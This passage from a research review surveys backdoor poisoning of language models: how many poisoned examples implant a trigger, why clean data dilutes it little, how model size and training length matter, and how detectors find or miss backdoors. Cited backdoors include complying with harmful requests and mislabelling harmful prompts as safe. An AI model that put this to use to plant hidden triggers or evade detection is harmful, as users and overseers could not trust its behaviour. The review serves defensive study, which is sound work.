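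The amount of clean text the model had already trained on made little difference either. The team gave the same poisoned batches to checkpoints saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 steps, at the same learning rate. After four batches, all three had learned the backdoor well.

However, when the team raised the poisoned share of a batch from 10% to 25% or 50%, the model needed more poisoned examples to reach the same success rate. They suggest that learning the rule takes a certain number of successive updates, and that a batch with a larger poisoned share uses up more examples in a single update. In the checkpoint experiment, for example, the four fully poisoned batches contained more than 4,000 examples. In a large corpus with a few hundred poisoned documents, two rarely share a batch, so the number of poisoned documents is almost the same as the number of updates that include one.

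Clean training after the last poisoned example can undo a backdoor. Once the backdoor's success rate in Pythia was close to 100%, Souly and colleagues trained the model on clean text alone for at least another 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens. The success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the earlier training. The team compared only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about the cause. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with all the poisoned examples at the start, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards brought the success rate almost to zero.

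The finding that the amount of clean data hardly matters therefore applies when poisoned examples are scattered throughout training. The last one then usually comes close to the end, so the model has little time to forget it.

### How many examples fine-tuning takes

Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pre-training, so researchers can vary the amount of clean data far more. Souly's team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, again with a language switch as the planted behaviour. At all three sizes, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. The number needed therefore less than doubled while the dataset grew 100-fold, which puts $\gamma$ below about 0.13. This is stronger evidence against dilution than the pre-training runs, because the model stayed the same.

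In equations the team fitted to their fine-tuning results, the number of poisoned examples needed grows roughly as $\log\log n$, where $n$ is the size of the dataset. By the equations for Llama and GPT-3.5, a dataset 100 times as large requires only about three to five more poisoned examples. Other equations could fit the same data, so these may not hold outside the range the team measured. The learning rate had a larger effect than dataset size. In the 1,000-example dataset, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

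Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters in 161 runs, separately varying the number of poisoned examples (25 to 3,181) and clean examples (795 to 3,181). They counted a run as successful if the planted behaviour appeared on at least 90% of prompts with the trigger. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when 750 examples made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

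The sweep is good evidence that backdoor learning requires a minimum number of poisoned examples, but weaker evidence that their share has no effect. Success also rose with the share, from none of the 18 runs below 15% to all four above 65%, though not steadily in between. Some of this rise was inevitable, because runs with more poisoned examples usually had a higher poisoned share too. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, and runs with more clean data also trained for more steps.

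Near the minimum, results varied widely between seeds. Four runs with the same 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples had success rates from 23% to 99.7%, although their final training losses were almost identical. The minimum therefore can't be located precisely from this sweep.

The ratio of poisoned to clean examples did affect whether models that learned the behaviour limited it to prompts with the trigger. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 successful runs showed the behaviour on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did.

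Neither 250 documents nor 750 examples is a universal threshold. The two studies planted different behaviours in different models at different stages of training, and for GPT-3.5, changing the learning rate alone changed the number of poisoned examples needed more than fourfold.

### When clean examples make a backdoor stronger

Learning a backdoor can also require clean data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 poisoned examples of a routine task. The trigger was a person's name, and the planted behaviour was to answer in German. After training on these examples alone, the model never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 clean examples of the same task without the name, the model answered in German on 72% of prompts containing the name and on none of the control prompts.

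Longer training doesn't explain the increase. A model trained on only the 5,000 poisoned examples, for as many steps as the largest mixture took, still never answered in German. With 20 times as many poisoned examples and no clean ones, it answered in German at most 4% of the time. When the dataset size was fixed, the rate of German answers was zero if all the examples were clean or all were poisoned, and highest when about 30% were poisoned. A repeat with new data showed the same rise and fall but a lower peak, so the share that produces the most German answers is uncertain.

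The effect also appeared in a small classifier of handwritten digits, where the trigger was a white patch and the planted behaviour was to label the digit as a 7. The team tested the trigger on digits that had never carried the patch in training. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits used in the poisoned examples raised the trigger's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5%. Adding the same number of clean images of other digits lowered it to 6.2%. Every run took the same number of training steps, so the difference came from which digits the clean images showed.

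Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always occur together, so either could explain the behaviour. Linking the behaviour to the task requires a smaller change, because the task is a much larger part of the input than the trigger, which is a name. The model therefore learns a weak association between the task and the behaviour, which has no effect on ordinary questions. Clean examples show the same task without the behaviour, leaving the trigger as the only feature that can account for it.

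In their formula, the fraction of the behaviour that the model attributes to the trigger is

$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}.$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same task). The constants $a$ and $c$ measure how strongly a penalty on changing the model resists a new response, with $a$ for the task and $c$ for the trigger. Both are in units of examples, and $c$ is much larger than $a$. The table uses the team's illustrative values, $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, with $q=1$.

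| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Fraction attributed to the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.76 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 0.25 |

The formula reproduces the main results, including that more poisoned data does not on its own help the model learn the backdoor, and that a minimum number of poisoned examples is needed. With 100,000 clean examples, 400 poisoned examples had no effect, while 500 produced German answers 18% of the time by the end of training.

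This explanation doesn't account for every result. Gemma 3 4B, a smaller model, learned the backdoor without any clean data once it had at least 50,000 poisoned examples. Very large amounts of clean data could also weaken a backdoor again. With 500 poisoned examples, the German answers almost disappeared when the team raised the number of clean examples from 50,000 to 200,000, so that most batches contained no poisoned example. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the backdoor survived even with only about one poisoned example in every two batches.

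The formula also suggests why the share might not matter in pre-training. When similar clean examples are plentiful, the last term in the denominator disappears and

$$L\approx\frac{1}{1+c/n_p},$$

which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. A pre-training corpus contains a vast amount of ordinary text without the trigger, so it probably provides all the contrast the model can use. Further clean text would then make no difference. This is an inference from a model of fine-tuning, and it depends on $c$ staying constant as the dataset grows. In the regression, the penalty applies once to the whole dataset. In pre-training, weight decay and interference from other text act at every step. If their total effect grew in proportion to the corpus, $c$ would grow too, and $c/n_p$ would depend on the share after all.

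### The strength of the trigger

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, instead analyse how strong a trigger must be for a backdoor to work when poisoned examples make up a given share of the data. Their data consists of two classes of points, each spread around its own average. The attacker takes a share $\pi$ of one class, shifts those points by a distance $\alpha$ in a fixed direction, and gives them the wrong label. The shift is the trigger, and $\alpha$ is its strength.

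They first consider a linear classifier, which stands for a network whose internal features stay fixed during training. The poisoned points tilt the classifier by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha$. A new input with the trigger moves a distance $\alpha$ in the same direction, so its score changes by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. For the attack to keep the same success rate, this product must stay the same:

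$$\pi\alpha^2=\text{constant}\quad\Rightarrow\quad\alpha\propto\pi^{-1/2}.$$

They then add a feature that the network can learn, the square of the input's position along one direction. When that direction matches the trigger, the poisoned data gives the feature a weight proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. The feature itself has a value of about $\alpha^2$ on an input with the trigger, so the score changes in proportion to $\pi\alpha^4$:

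$$\pi\alpha^4=\text{constant}\quad\Rightarrow\quad\alpha\propto\pi^{-1/4}.$$

If the poisoned share falls by a factor of 10,000, the fixed-feature model needs a trigger 100 times as strong, while the feature-learning model needs one 10 times as strong. In both models, accuracy on clean inputs hardly changes while the share is small. Simulations on artificial data and on data matched to three image collections showed nearly the same scaling. A neural network also needed weaker triggers when it could learn features than when its features were fixed.

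The paper presents this as a mechanism consistent with the near-constant number of poisoned examples that Souly's team found. It shows why networks that learn features can pick up rare triggers more easily than simpler theories suggest, but it doesn't yet predict a constant number. The analysis assumes unlimited data, so the number of poisoned examples doesn't appear in it. The required strength still rises as the share falls. For an attacker who always uses the same trigger, both laws imply a minimum share, which means $\gamma=1$.

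Souly's experiments contradict that prediction if the trigger has the same effective strength in every run. In the smallest model, 100 poisoned documents failed to create a backdoor, even though their share of the training data was almost nine times that of the 250 documents that succeeded in the largest model. Larger models might respond more strongly to the same phrase, but that wouldn't explain why a higher share also failed where a lower one succeeded within the 600-million-parameter model. The prediction probably fails because it doesn't account for the effects of having a finite number of examples and training steps, which Seddik and Seddik leave to future work. Their simulations also used shares between 1% and 36%, thousands of times higher than those in pre-training, and it isn't obvious how to measure the strength of a phrase in a language model.

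### Why dilution seems to affect verbatim text more

Corpus size does affect verbatim memorisation, since the Hubble models memorised less from the same number of copies when the corpus was larger. Several differences between the experiments could explain the contrast with backdoors.

The success threshold may explain part of the difference between the two sets of results. Dilution in Hubble was most visible for texts with few copies. With 256 copies, a model's loss still identified the planted texts perfectly in the corpus of 500 billion tokens. Souly's team used a similar number of poisoned documents, 250, and the successful models exceeded the team's threshold at least fourfold. A backdoor could therefore have become considerably weaker in the larger corpora and still passed. Both sets of results are measured, but the idea that the threshold hides dilution is an inference.

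Larger models also learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution of poisoned examples when model and corpus grow together. Direct evidence for this comes from memorisation of verbatim text, and the effect probably helped the larger models in Souly's pre-training runs. This effect can't explain why 100 times as much clean data made so little difference to GPT-3.5, because the model was the same size each time.

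Another possibility is that ordinary text interferes little with a rare trigger. If a phrase almost never occurs in clean data, few updates will change the model's response to it. This is plausible because Eichin and colleagues found that other training data had almost no average effect on the rare texts Pythia could recite. But the Hubble models forgot their planted passages, which were also rare. For this explanation to hold, ordinary text would have to interfere less with triggers than with rare passages, and none of these studies measured whether it does.

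Another inference is that a backdoor may need less storage than a memorised passage. Every poisoned example teaches the same short rule, whereas reciting a passage requires the model to get dozens of particular tokens right.

The calculation of fading gains used for the Hubble texts also shows what all of these explanations have to account for. If each of $N$ poisoned examples, spread evenly over a run of $T$ tokens, adds a gain $a$ that fades exponentially with time constant $\tau$, the strength of the backdoor at the end is about

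$$aN\,\frac{\tau}{T}\left(1-e^{-T/\tau}\right).$$

When the run is much shorter than $\tau$, this is close to $aN$ and only the number matters. When the run is much longer, it is close to $aN\tau/T$, which is proportional to the share. On this account, the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant only if the gains last for most of the run or larger models gain more from each example. The decline in Pythia over a few billion tokens of clean text seems too fast for the gains to last for the hundreds of billions of tokens that the first explanation requires.

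However, the fading may not be exponential. In one test, Souly and colleagues found that the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further drop of the same size took many times more training than the last. Fading of that kind would make the corpus size matter much less. It would also make it risky to assume that 250 documents are enough in a run of 15 trillion tokens, where they would be about 60 billion tokens apart.

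The share may still be the better measure of general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, compared models trained with corrupted text to matched models trained without it. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text was approximately

$$\Delta\approx C\varepsilon^{a},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share, and $C$ and the exponent $a$ both depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. They used larger shares than backdoor studies do and didn't measure whether any backdoor worked. Still, the result is a reminder that an attack can succeed at a share far too small to have a noticeable effect on overall quality.

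To test whether backdoors resist dilution better than verbatim text, researchers would have to plant both in the same training runs. They could train billion-parameter models on corpora of 20, 100 and 500 billion tokens, each containing harmless backdoors and ordinary passages that appear between 16 and 1,024 times. One run could test several triggers, since Clarke and colleagues taught a single model five at once. For both kinds of planted text, the researchers would measure the gain in log probability over a model trained without it, rather than setting a threshold for success. They could then calculate how many appearances produce the same gain in each corpus, and estimate $\gamma$ separately for backdoors and passages.

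If the two values of $\gamma$ were similar, the apparent difference would come mostly from how earlier studies defined success. If backdoors had the lower value, the researchers could repeat the runs with triggers that often occur in clean text, where a higher $\gamma$ would suggest interference. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on the same corpora would test the role of model size. If $\gamma$ were well above zero at each model size, but the number of poisoned examples needed stayed constant when model and corpus grew together, the greater sample efficiency of larger models would explain the constant number in pre-training.

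## How model size and training length affect backdoor learning

A model needs more flexibility to learn both its ordinary task and a backdoor than to learn the task alone. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, proved that in a simplified setting, this extra flexibility is both necessary and sufficient for a backdoor.

### When a backdoor is possible

Their setting is a classifier with two possible labels. Its memorisation capacity is the largest number $k$ of separate sets of inputs, $X_1,\dots,X_k$, that it could label in any way at all without making errors on ordinary data. For every choice of labels $b_1,\dots,b_k$, some classifier $\hat h$ of the same type must satisfy

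$$\hat h(x)=b_i \text{ for all } x\in X_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr\bigl[\hat h(x)=h^*(x)\bigr]=1,$$

where $h^*$ gives the true labels and the probability is over ordinary data.

Suppose every ordinary input is a point on the horizontal axis of a plane, between −10 and 10, and its true label is the sign of $x_1$. A linear classifier predicts the sign of $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. Because $x_2$ is always zero for ordinary inputs, $w_2$ doesn't affect their labels, so an attacker can set it freely. If the trigger moves a point up by 1, a classifier with $w_1=1$ and $w_2=11$ labels every triggered input positive and every ordinary input correctly. In general, when ordinary data occupies only $s$ of $d$ dimensions, a linear classifier has a memorisation capacity of at least $d-s$. If ordinary inputs instead fill a convex region, and triggered inputs must also lie in it, the capacity is zero and no backdoor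 can succeed.

The number of poisoned examples that is enough for a backdoor is proportional to

$$\frac{\text{VC}+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, $\delta$ is the chance that the whole attack fails, and VC is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a type of classifier is. The amount of clean data doesn't appear, which fits the near-constant numbers in the poisoning experiments. The VC dimension does appear, and it is higher for more flexible classifiers. But the formula gives a number that is enough, not the smallest that would work, so it doesn't show that larger models need more poisoned examples.

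This capacity counts what a classifier can learn on top of the correct answers, so it differs from capacity in bits. A capacity of one is enough for a backdoor. Manoj and Blum assume that training fits every example, and they note that their results don't automatically cover deep networks. Large networks almost certainly have some spare capacity, so the theory doesn't show how quickly a network of a given size will learn a backdoor.

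### Accurate classifiers that do not learn the backdoor

Regularisation can remove the spare flexibility. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, trained classifiers to minimise

$$L(\text{clean data})+\beta\,L(\text{poisoned data})+\lambda\,\Omega,$$

where $\Omega$ is a penalty on complexity and $\lambda$ is its strength. They raised $\beta$ from 0 to 1 and plotted the loss on test images containing the trigger. A steep early fall means that the classifier learns the backdoor even when the poisoned examples count for little.

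Strongly regularised classifiers had much flatter curves. On tasks such as telling aeroplanes from frogs, with 10% of the training images poisoned, some settings gave high accuracy on clean images while the backdoor mostly failed. These settings reduced accuracy slightly, and there were fewer of them when the trigger was larger or more visible.

The team also fine-tuned two image networks, ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50, for 10 or 50 epochs. The table shows the attack success rate with 5% and 15% of the data poisoned, and clean accuracy in the 5% runs.

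| Network | Epochs | Success, 5% poisoned | Success, 15% poisoned | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 42% | 88% | 96% |
| ResNet-18 | 50 | 53% | 89% | 97% |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 72% | 94% | 98% |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 81% | 95% | 99% |

At a 5% poisoning rate, the larger network raised the backdoor's success rate by about 30 percentage points, and training five times as long raised it by about 10. At a 15% poisoning rate, the larger network added only 6 points, but success was already near its maximum, which can hide an effect of size. The networks also differ in architecture, so size alone may not explain the 30-point gap.

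### Larger language models trained on the same data

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained language models of three sizes from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then gave each model clean post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, in this case an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. The backdoor was an unwanted action by the agent. The table shows results after post-training for the most effective configuration they tried.

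| Parameters | Success at least once in 32 attempts | Range over three training runs | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 13% | 0.5–31% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 52% | 24–84% | 11% |
| 4 billion | 93% | 88–97% | 51% |

Performance on clean inputs was about the same as in models trained without poisoned data. Backdoor success was much lower in other configurations, and close to zero at every model size in the weakest one.

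If every attempt had the same 11% chance of success, 32 attempts would produce at least one success on about 97% of prompts. The middle model succeeded at least once on only 52% of prompts, so its successes must have been concentrated in particular prompts and training runs. The rate over 32 attempts is relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, but the rate per attempt is a better measure of how strongly a model has learned the behaviour.

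Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models retain the backdoor better through post-training, but their results support this only weakly. After the first stage of post-training, the three models had average success rates of 14%, 56% and 92%, and the two later stages changed these by about 4 percentage points at most. Before post-training, the rates were low and irregular, but the models hadn't yet learned the answer format the test required. The larger models may therefore have learned the backdoor better in the first place.

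### Why other studies find no trend with size

Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples needed to implant a backdoor was nearly constant across model sizes. But their larger models also trained on more clean text, which may have hidden a tendency for larger models to learn backdoors more easily. Hu's models all saw the same poisoned text at the same intervals, so a difference between sizes could show up.

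The planted behaviours also differed. Souly's models only had to produce gibberish, and the team tested them straight after pre-training. Hu's models had to keep a more specific behaviour through further training and apply it in a new format. This seems to have been much harder to teach, since the 0.1% share amounts to 100 million tokens, over 200 times as many as in Souly's 250 documents. When a small model can learn a behaviour reliably, a larger one has little room to do better. This may also be why *MetaBackdoor* (2026) found that both small and large models, ranging from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, learned its backdoor during fine-tuning.

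Even with fixed data, the trend does not hold for every model family. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on datasets of 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were poisoned. Larger models generally learned harmful behaviour faster, but the Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend. Only one of the three datasets involved a trigger, and the team calls the evidence for an effect of model size on that dataset "inconclusive but suggestive".

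In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and found no consistent pattern with model size. Their six base models come from four families, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate, but the three Llama models don't show a common trend either. The table gives the success rate of the strongest backdoor of each kind.

| Planted behaviour | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
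|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 38% | 82% | 40% |
| Labelling harmful prompts as safe | 100% | 15% | 96% |
| Answering in a negative tone | 83% | 71% | 8% |
| Negative comments about one person | 95% | 97% | 100% |

The developers had already post-trained these models, which probably made some behaviours harder to plant than others. The models also come from different Llama releases. The results show that other differences between models can outweigh any effect of size, but they don't rule out such an effect when everything else is equal.

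### Backdoors and random changes in tiny models

In *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024) compared backdoors with other memorised content in TinyMem, a set of models with 2 to 16 layers and 0.4 to 9.6 million parameters. They trained some on number sequences that follow a simple rule and others on Wikipedia. In one version of the data, they made small random changes to some sequences, so a model could reproduce those sequences only by memorising them. In the other, a trigger was followed by a single token repeated to the end of the sequence.

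Models of every size learned the backdoor completely within five epochs. They memorised the random changes much more gradually, and deeper models usually memorised more of them. By the end of training, a four-layer model of number sequences had learned 99.5% of the backdoored sequences but only 35% of the randomly changed ones. For the Wikipedia model, the figures were 100% and 13%.

Every backdoored example follows the same rule, while a model has to learn each random change separately, and this is a likelier explanation for the difference than a lack of capacity. In the number models, the backdoor worked on sequences the researchers had left out of training, so the models had learned a rule that applied to new inputs. The models probably had enough capacity for the random changes. If each of 50 tokens has a 10% chance of moving up or down by one, as in the study's example, the changes in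 one sequence contain about 28 bits. A thousand such sequences contain about 28,000 bits, roughly 1% of what a model with 814,000 parameters could store at 3.6 bits per parameter.

However, the two kinds of content did not appear equally often. In the Wikipedia data, each backdoored text had 100 copies, while the randomly changed texts had between 1 and 1,000. Repeating one token is also about the simplest behaviour a backdoor could have. Because every model reached 100% so soon, the final success rates can't show whether larger models learn backdoors more easily.

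Preventing a model from memorising random changes doesn't necessarily prevent it from learning a backdoor. In the number models, a penalty on how sharply a model's output can respond to its input cut memorisation of the random changes from 35% to almost zero but left the backdoor at 99.8%. No method applied during training stopped the backdoor in these models without ruining their accuracy, which is less encouraging than Cinà's results with simpler classifiers.

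### More passes over the same poisoned examples

A backdoor that seems absent after a short training run can appear with longer training. In *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied a method in which a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model's probabilities guide the student's updates. The teacher refused harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The student started without a backdoor and trained on 1,000 clean prompts plus a small number containing the trigger.

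With 10 poisoned prompts and a student and teacher of 3 billion parameters each, the backdoor's success rate was near zero after 8 epochs and about 67% after 16. With 7 billion parameters each, the rate reached only 27%, and most of the increase came in the last two epochs. It was still rising when training stopped, so these results don't show that larger students resist backdoors.

When the teacher was larger than the student, the rate stayed near zero for all 16 epochs. Student size can't explain this, since the 3-billion-parameter student learned the backdoor from a teacher of its own size but not from one with 7 billion parameters. With more poisoned prompts, students did learn from larger teachers. With 3% of prompts poisoned, the rate for a 1.5-billion-parameter student rose from near zero at epoch 8 to about 81% at epoch 16.

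The delay probably comes partly from the training method. The teacher's feedback applies directly only to tokens that the student already ranks among its most likely choices. At first, these include few of the tokens the teacher prefers in response to the trigger. Luo and colleagues found that the overlap between the two models' choices grew slowly for eight epochs while the success rate hardly moved, then both rose quickly. Ordinary fine-tuning supplies the target tokens directly, so it won't necessarily have the same delay.

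These runs lengthened training by repeating the poisoned prompts, so the results may not apply to runs extended with clean data.

Training length also affects whether a defender can find the backdoor. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, planted backdoors in a small text classifier with light, moderate or heavy training on the poisoned data. They tested three detectors on two datasets with three kinds of trigger, which gave 18 settings. In 12 of these, both light and heavy training made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training did.

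The study shows that a stronger backdoor isn't always easier to find. Two of the detectors use the gradient to search for an input that causes the unwanted label. After light training, the model's loss on that label remains fairly high even with the correct trigger, so a detector may reach the trigger and not recognise it. Heavy training makes the model respond to the exact trigger and hardly at all to similar inputs, so the search has no useful gradient to follow. The third detector examines the model's parameters, which heavy training moved far outside the range of the models the detector had learned from. The study used one small model, so the pattern may differ in large ones.

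### What clean accuracy and memorisation tests can reveal

High accuracy on clean inputs doesn't rule out a backdoor. Luo's student models became safer on prompts without the trigger while they were learning the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues found that backdoored models' average scores on four standard tests stayed within about 2.5% of those of matching clean models, though scores on one of the tests, which measures truthfulness, shifted by up to 10%. Such a shift can be a warning sign, but a defender needs a clean model for comparison to notice it, and may not have one.

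Memorisation tests can't rule out a backdoor, because a model can learn the rule behind it without being able to recite any poisoned example. A model can also recite a poisoned example without applying the rule to new prompts. Extracting memorised text can still help a defender. Hughes and colleagues describe a method that recovers poisoned examples a model has memorised, though it assumes a single fixed trigger phrase.

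A direct test compares the probability of the unwanted behaviour with and without the trigger. This works well for researchers who planted the backdoor, but a defender first has to find the trigger. When Hughes and colleagues added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and ranked the list by success rate, the real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases. That is promising for single-token triggers, but a search through single tokens could miss a trigger that is a long phrase or a style of writing.

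### How to settle the effect of size

A decisive experiment would vary model size and the amount of clean data separately. Researchers could train each of Hu's three model sizes twice, once on 100 billion tokens and once on 20 tokens per parameter, with the same number of poisoned documents in every run. The poisoned documents would teach several harmless behaviours, from very easy to hard. If backdoor success rose with model size only when all models had the same amount of clean data, larger models would be learning more from each poisoned document, but dilution by the extra clean data would be cancelling that gain in the other runs. If it rose in both sets of runs, the gain from size would outweigh the loss from dilution.

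The researchers should measure how much the trigger changes log probability, not just its success rate. They should also test each model before and after identical clean post-training, each time using a format the model has already learned. A gap between model sizes that exists before post-training would come from learning the backdoor, while one that appears only afterwards would come from better retention.

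Based on the computing time Hu and colleagues report, a full set of six pre-training runs would take about 4,500 GPU-hours. Their smallest model's success rate ranged from 0.5% to 31% across otherwise identical runs, so each setting would need several repeats.
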